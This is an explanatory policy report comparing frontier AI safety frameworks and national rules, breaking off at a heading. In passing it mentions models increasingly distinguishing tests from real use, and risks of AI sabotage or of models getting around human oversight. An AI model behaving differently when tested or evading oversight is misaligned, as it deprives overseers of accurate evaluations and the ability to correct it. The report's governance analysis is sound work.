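# Turning company and national AI safety frameworks into common international rules

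## What are safety frameworks, and what would harmonising them mean?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides a framework into three parts: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance, which covers who in the company is responsible for the first two.

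The European Union, US states, China and South Korea all have laws, codes or formal guidance that affect frontier models. A single model sold worldwide can fall under several of these as well as its developer's own policy. Harmonisation means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same, or at least making them all meet an agreed minimum. Full harmonisation, which does not exist as of December 2026, would give every frontier developer the same danger thresholds, tests, reporting duties and penalties.

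### Why the risks cross borders

Three dangers come up most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the AI itself.

The evidence on biological risk has moved quickly. In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) said that even the best models probably could not yet enable many more people to deploy a catastrophic weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, and the same review says it is hard to judge how much the need to obtain materials still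 holds back would-be attackers.

The evidence on cyber risk is more direct. An AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is the most speculative of the three risks. The review judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities but were gaining relevant ones. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which complicates any policy that relies on tests.

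These harms spread beyond the country where a developer trained the model. Pathogens and malicious code cross borders, customers reach a model over the internet, and a thief who copies its weights (the trained parameters that make it work) can run it anywhere. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, concludes that countries need to coordinate their evaluations, verification and incident reporting. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also acknowledges that the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

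### An if-then commitment, step by step

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model reaches a specified capability, specific safeguards will be in place before development or release continues. The Carnegie Endowment paper works through an example involving chemical and biological weapons.

The developer first defines the capability, which here is the ability to give a malicious person interactive advice good enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

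The next step is to test the model. Ideally, researchers would give capable people with no relevant expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Researchers can approximate it by having volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to record novices consulting a human expert and check whether the model answers their questions as well as the expert did. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, is a written examination in biology or chemistry. Cheap tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one, because a model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, while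 a model that does well might or might not be able to.

A sensible threshold leaves a buffer, so that the developer's duty to act begins when test results suggest the capability is near. Testers also have to try hard to draw out the model's best performance, since a model can look harmless until someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools.

Once a model meets the threshold, the developer needs two kinds of safeguard. The first must reliably stop even determined users from getting the dangerous advice. The developer might monitor requests, train the model to refuse dangerous ones, and hire a "red team" of specialists to attack these defences. The second must make it very unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain the model's weights.

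If the developer cannot provide these safeguards, it does not release the model or even keep a copy. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

The scheme is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the danger is imminent expects the safeguards to apply soon, while a sceptic expects to pay only for some testing. But the scheme depends on the tests, and METR, a group that tests AI models, warned in an early statement of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

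### From one company's policy to sixteen signatures

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind from a major AI company. The policy covered catastrophic risks, meaning harm caused directly by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic credits the idea for such policies to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

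Anthropic based the structure on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable for these to matter much. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined and promised to write the Level 4 tests before training a Level 3 model. It also committed to pause whenever it could build a model but could not meet the safety requirements for it, a commitment it changed in 2026.

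A week later, METR set out what a good policy should state: the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed, the tests, the response if protections fall short, and how outsiders can check that the company is keeping its commitments. METR did not think voluntary promises would be enough. It described these policies as practice for industry standards, outside audits, regulation and eventually international enforcement, for which it mentioned treaties and conditional sanctions.

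OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework graded models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). A model could be graded high on weapons, for example, if it gave meaningful help that let anyone who had taken an introductory biology course create a threat. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below.

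Google DeepMind published its version on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and "early warning evaluations" to detect a model approaching them. This was a looser promise than the other two because, as the Carnegie Endowment paper points out, Google DeepMind left the choice of safeguards for each level to case-by-case judgment.

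Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies put their names to a shared text. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to:

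- assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they chose them;
- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold;
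- assign staff and resources to the work, and report publicly on it, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

Each signatory company agreed to set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The text sets no common threshold and provides for no inspector or penalties. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank comparison of Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, recommended that a government agency or an industry body write standard risk thresholds for all companies.

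### Degrees of alignment

"Common rules" can mean several things, and a hypothetical case shows why the choice matters. Suppose countries A and B both require a biology test before a model's release, in which novices attempt laboratory tasks that stand in for steps in making a pathogen. 10% of novices finish the tasks without AI, and 18% finish with the new model. Country A requires extra safeguards once the share who finish with the model's help reaches 20%, and country B once it reaches 15%. Each country also requires the test to be run at a laboratory it has approved.

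| Arrangement | What A and B agree | What happens to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | One test and one trigger, say 15% | It needs extra safeguards in both countries |
| Common minimum | Safeguards at 20% or sooner; either country may be stricter | A allows release as it is; B, keeping its 15% trigger, demands safeguards |
| Mutual recognition | Each keeps its own rules but accepts a model that the other has cleared | A clears it, and B must then let it in without extra safeguards |
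| Compatible paperwork | Each keeps its own rules; developers report results in one format | A allows release and B demands safeguards, but officials can compare the two trials |

In the strict sense, only identical rules and a common minimum count as harmonisation. Under mutual recognition, both countries keep their own rules, but in this example B's stricter trigger no longer applies to developers cleared in A. Countries therefore tend to need some confidence in each other's standards before they agree to mutual recognition. They can also limit recognition to test results. B might accept a trial from A's laboratory, for example, and still apply its own 15% trigger to the result.

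Identical rules do not by themselves end duplicate testing. If countries A and B adopt the same trigger but each requires testing in its own laboratory, the developer pays for two trials. Compatible paperwork is the least ambitious arrangement and does not change the level of protection in each country. It may still be a useful start, since officials cannot recognise each other's results if they cannot read them.

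### What happens when someone breaks a rule

How closely rules match is one matter and how firmly they bind is another. Suppose a developer skips the biology test altogether.

If the test was a voluntary commitment, like those from Seoul, the developer faces criticism and may lose some customers or staff, but no regulator can fine it just for breaking the promise. If the test was part of a technical standard, a detailed specification from a standards body, an auditor can refuse or withdraw a certificate, which matters only if buyers, insurers or the law require one. If national law required the test, a regulator or court can fine the company or order it to withdraw the model, where the statute provides for this.

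A treaty binds states, so it usually affects a developer only when the developer's own government passes or enforces a law. If a government lets a domestic developer skip a test that the treaty requires, other governments can protest, use any dispute procedure in the treaty, or suspend their own obligations under it.

In practice these instruments overlap. Bengio and colleagues describe the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary framework that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. A company that leaves the code must still comply with the Act. A more binding instrument does not guarantee stricter content. Governments could sign a treaty that requires only compatible paperwork, while companies could informally agree to adopt identical tests.

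### The basic case for common rules

The argument for common rules usually runs in three steps, and they are not equally strong.

One country's rules only partly protect its people, because harm can cross borders. If one country requires safeguards on AI models and another does not, someone in the second can still use an unprotected model to start an epidemic that reaches the first. This is hard to dispute if one accepts that models could give serious help with biological weapons, though how likely that is remains in doubt.

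A developer that dislikes B's rules might also move its research, training runs or first release to A, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. This is an argument from incentives, and it is easy to overstate. Staff and data centres are costly to move, and B can reduce the advantage of moving by applying its law to every model sold in B, wherever it was built. That does not help with customers elsewhere, or with open-weight models that people in B download from abroad. Competition can cause similar problems even if no developer moves. METR worried in 2023 that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer carry on if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other options, such as pressing for regulation. The strength of a commitment with that clause therefore depends on the rules that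 apply to other developers.

The last step in the argument is that duplicate rules take money and staff time without adding safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that harmonising how companies carry out their frameworks would give them clear and consistent expectations and let outsiders compare one company's assurances with another's. Its members would save money from this, which is a reason to treat the argument with some care but does not make it wrong. However, some duplication may add safety. Filling in the same information on two forms protects nobody, but a second test of the same model can be worth paying for because it may reveal an ability that the first team missed.

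These steps also support different remedies. Cross-border harm and relocation are reasons for a common minimum that many countries would accept but that is still strict enough to matter. Duplicate cost is a reason for mutual recognition or shared paperwork, and a government can want those savings without wanting a common minimum.

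## How far do existing company and national rules agree?

Some frontier developers already write one document for several regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the safety framework that California law requires and the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. The technology news site TensorFeed points out that a company selling in both places now has two regulators reading the same kind of disclosure.

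One document can satisfy both company rules and the law because the two share an origin. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. As of December 2026, the rules largely agree on which dangers to look for, on publishing a framework and on reporting incidents, although reporting deadlines vary widely. They differ much more on how much risk is acceptable, when a developer must stop, who checks its work, and whether the rules cover models used only inside the company.

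### Three company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. It names four situations that call for stronger safeguards:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe;
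- a model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon of this kind;
- AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- a model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

For each situation, Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow that advice if competitors ignore it. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the danger left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's policy sets no separate thresholds for cyberattacks or mass manipulation. Anthropic uses separate documents to address laws that go further than the policy.

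OpenAI also keeps its voluntary policy apart from its legal one. The voluntary policy, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that this version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI has been rewriting the policy since August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

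OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restores manipulation as a risk category because the EU's Code lists it. It also covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sorts models into three tiers for each of these other dangers. On weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and Tier 3 if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI has no working tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and prefers to watch for abuse after release.

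Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its critical capability levels cover the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The framework takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

### What governments require

Most of the government rules start from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts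 of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it did not propose delaying these duties.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must write a framework, assess four named risks, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release the model.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

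South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It identifies high-performance systems by a combination of computation, capability and effect on society, with a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Developers of such systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

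China's frontier-risk documents are non-binding guidance. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. GCSP reports that the framework has a separate tier for advanced systems, set close to the South Korean compute level. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, wrote a framework closer to the American company policies. It calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. China's binding rules on public AI services, in force since 2023, deal mainly with content and require security assessments for services that could sway public opinion.

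The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. The administration has kept the scheme confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compare it with other frameworks. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group ARI and its allies sent on 9 September, urged Trump to publish the scheme.

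On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking by the models, bring in independent assessors and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the deal "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the companies must set up internal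 safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

Federal law could still override state AI laws. Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse at the end of September, after earlier attempts to pre-empt state AI rules, and that Trump opposed federal legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft bill in June with its own compute threshold. Trump's order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

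| Rules | Who they cover | Risks named | Duties before release | Incident deadline | Outside assessment | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Framework, tests, report to AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
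| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Published framework and transparency report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required; developer discloses any use of outsiders | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Close to California | Close to California | Close to California | 72 hours | Close to California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
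| South Korea AI Basic Act | About 10²⁶ operations, plus capability and impact tests | Risks to life, safety and basic rights | Risk assessment and reduction | No fixed deadline in the Act | Not required | 30 million won |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Developers and users, as guidance | Includes weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Testing and risk grading | Hours, under separate cybersecurity rules | No binding frontier requirement | None under the guidance |
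| US order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Mainly cybersecurity | Up to 30 days' government access | None announced | Government testing | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Dangerous capabilities, misalignment, hacking by models | Internal controls | None announced | Independent assessors | None |

### The shared list of dangers

Nearly every document that lists specific dangers includes biological and chemical weapons and some form of loss of control. Cyberattacks are almost as common, though Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for them. Mass manipulation is on the EU's list and the Shanghai framework's but not California's or Anthropic's, and OpenAI includes it but hasn't worked out how to measure it. The GCSP article says nobody disputes these four risks, but the documents support about half of that claim.

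Two companies could also both report that they check for biological risk but mean different things by it. OpenAI's baseline for measuring a model's help to novices is the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's baseline for measuring help with new weapons is a world with the best models of 2023.

Publishing a framework has become normal among the largest developers. The Frontier Model Forum counted 12 published company frameworks in 2025. Ten of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published one, and the other two frameworks came from Nvidia and the start-up Magic. The Forum found growing agreement on how frameworks are structured but significant variation in how companies carry them out.

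METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for an imaginary developer, taking most of it from the EU Code and the rest from its own comparison of company policies. This suggests that a company can combine the Code and company policies without much difficulty. It is weaker evidence that the two require the same conduct, because a template leaves the specific numbers for the company to fill in.

### One incident, four authorities

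Suppose a developer offers services in the EU, the United States and China. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 it confirms that thieves have copied a frontier model's weights from its network. Attackers have used the copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient has died.

**Beijing.** China's frontier-risk guidance sets no legally enforceable reporting deadline, but its general cybersecurity reporting rules, in force since November 2025, do. If the breach happened on a network in China and is rated "relatively major" or above on the official scale, the developer has four hours, until 1 p.m. the same day, to report it to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. An operator of critical infrastructure would have one hour.

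New York's RAISE Act gives the developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, so the developer must notify the state by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.

Under the EU's Code, the developer must report to the AI Office in Brussels by a deadline that depends on the harm. It has two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, though a hospital shutdown might or might not qualify. It has five days for a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, and ten days for a death. The theft alone makes a first report due by Saturday 6 March.

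The developer must report the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, by Tuesday 16 March. If the attack still puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The developer could meet every deadline by working to the shortest, but its first report would be rushed and probably less accurate, since it would not yet know much. The harder problem is that the authorities do not all define an incident the same way. If the thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt, the EU still expects a report within five days. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer may not have to report the theft to California.

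The GCSP article includes the theft of model weights among the incidents that California covers, without mentioning that condition. It proposes a standard definition and a common reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The deadline looks easier to agree on than the definition. Company policies would not be an obstacle to it, because OpenAI commits to reporting within whatever deadline the law sets.

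### How much risk is acceptable

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar figures but counts only deaths. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in its main policy, which focuses on far larger events, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 60 people would therefore be a catastrophe under SB 53 but might be too small for Anthropic's policy to cover, though the law would still require Anthropic to deal with it.

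None of these definitions specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act. The EU's Code requires each signatory to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI reviews its tiers, adds a safety margin and makes what it calls a holistic judgment of all the evidence. As a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. But a reader cannot work out from the document what probability of 50 deaths OpenAI would accept. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

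*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, found the same gap using a different method. It compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk-management standards, including ISO 31000, its counterpart for AI, and a standard for medical devices. Under these standards, an organisation should define risk, explain its criteria and connect its test results to the severity and likelihood of harm. The company frameworks often left these steps implicit. For example, a test score might trigger a safeguard without any explanation of how much danger the score represented.

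The standards were weaker than company frameworks in other respects. Ziosi and colleagues found that they were abstract and written for earlier kinds of AI, and that the general ones did not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, although some company frameworks did. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, whereas Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

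The memo covers five well-established frameworks, none of them Chinese or Korean, and predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, which moved further from fixed criteria. Anthropic had come to see its lists of required controls for future models as too rigid, so it dropped them and now expects a developer to make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

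### When a developer must stop

Anthropic's first policy included a general commitment to pause. The company has replaced it with a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

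That leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. Its reason is that careless rivals would otherwise set the pace, which is much the same reason METR gave for its escape clause in 2023. If Anthropic uses this reasoning to justify going ahead, it must publish its analysis of the competition and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

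OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. It may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is worded more firmly. Under that framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable.

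Events in 2026 tested these promises. In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It did so after a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and after finding that its own Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI also accepted new monitoring, whose computing overhead Constantin put at about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the critical level, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards. Under its 2023 policy, it could not have continued developing a critical model unless safeguards lowered the rating.

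Among the government texts, the EU's Code comes closest to a duty to stop, because signatories may not go ahead with a model whose risk they find unacceptable. The Shanghai framework calls for a halt to development or release in its red zone, but it is voluntary. SB 53 bans no model, but it lets California's attorney general seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own published framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep this compliance document separate from their voluntary policy, so California may be unable to enforce a pause commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy.

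On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, rather than any of these rules, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary US scheme works as licensing in practice. This is the strictest regime for developers, and other countries could not copy or recognise its criteria because they are secret.

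### Who checks the developer's work

The EU's Code calls for independent evaluators to test a model before release. A developer can skip this if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. That wording fits California law, which requires a developer to disclose the part outsiders played but not to use any.

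Anthropic has detailed rules for choosing reviewers but makes only a limited commitment to hold reviews. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer may publish criticism as long as it leaves out confidential information. At a minimum, Anthropic commits to a review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that outsiders could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Separately, an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but does not judge whether its models are safe.

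In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If the activated part is the threshold for automated research, the narrow guarantee of outside review now matters a lot.

The White House Accord goes further than California on this point, at least in principle, because all six signatories accepted independent assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but the question is fair while the companies are hiring auditors before the standards are in place.

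### Models used only in-house

A developer can run its most capable model internally for months before selling access, or never sell it at all. An insider can still use such a model to do harm, thieves can steal it, and it can act against its developer's wishes.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models it has already reported on. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses such risks. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework extends its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight.

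Governments' rules on internal use vary more. California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use, normally every three months. The EU AI Act ties most duties to placing a model on the European market. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, but it is unclear how much this adds for a model that its developer never intends to sell. The June order in Washington offers the government access before release, so officials have no fixed date to examine a model with no planned release. If a company spent a year using an unreleased model to build its successor, it would send California regular summaries, but EU regulators might not learn of the model until the successor went on sale.

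## What have governments and companies agreed so far?

Governments and AI companies have signed a series of joint texts since 2023, all of them voluntary. None provides for fines, inspectors or the expulsion of a signatory. A company or government that breaks a promise risks little more than criticism, so it matters a good deal whether outsiders can tell. They can in a few cases, because the promise included a deadline and a visible result. Many of the other promises are worded too loosely for anyone to prove a breach.

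### The first summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, officials encouraged frontier developers to publish details of their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Publishing these details became a formal commitment in Seoul six months later. At the summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and said they would study the risks together. They did not commit to requiring anything of developers.

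Two days before that summit, the G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for AI developers, after talks known as the Hiroshima process. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release, securing them against theft and reporting publicly on their limits. For more than a year nobody collected evidence on whether companies followed it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework, a questionnaire on how companies carry out the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their replies. Readers can now compare companies in one format, but the answers are self-reported and the OECD does not audit them.

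The next two big summits moved away from frontier risks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with spreading AI's economic benefits. Neither text gave frontier developers new safety duties.

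The table shows where the main governments stood on these declarations and on two more specific ones from late 2026.

| Text | US | China | UK | France | Japan | India | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
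| Call for Control, as of 22 September 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The United States and China both signed the texts agreed at Bletchley and New Delhi, which required very little of them. Neither has signed the two later texts, which come closer to describing rules.

### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

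The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the easiest to check, because each of the 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine met the deadline, several of them in the last days: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI published a draft that month and a finished version in August.

Four more companies have since joined the commitments, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As of December 2025, its list of published policies included none from six of the original 16 companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. By then they were ten months late and had faced no formal penalty. Some of the six may not train models at the frontier, which would make the lapse less serious. But Mistral competes near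 the frontier, and it later signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

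These marks depend heavily on the grading criteria. A company that copied the best practices from all 12 frameworks would still score only 52%, so much of the shortfall comes from things that no AI company does yet. The researchers work with SaferAI, a French non-profit that presses for stricter risk management, and a grader with lower expectations would have given higher marks. But anyone who reads the frameworks can easily confirm that the risk numbers are missing, and Ziosi and colleagues found much the same weakness.

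It is harder to settle whether companies have kept to the substance of the commitments. A critic could say that when Anthropic narrowed its pause commitment in 2026, it broke its Seoul promise to stop in extreme cases. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and that the Seoul text does not forbid revising them. Both readings are defensible, and the governments that organised the commitments did not appoint anyone to decide between them.

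### The Call for Control

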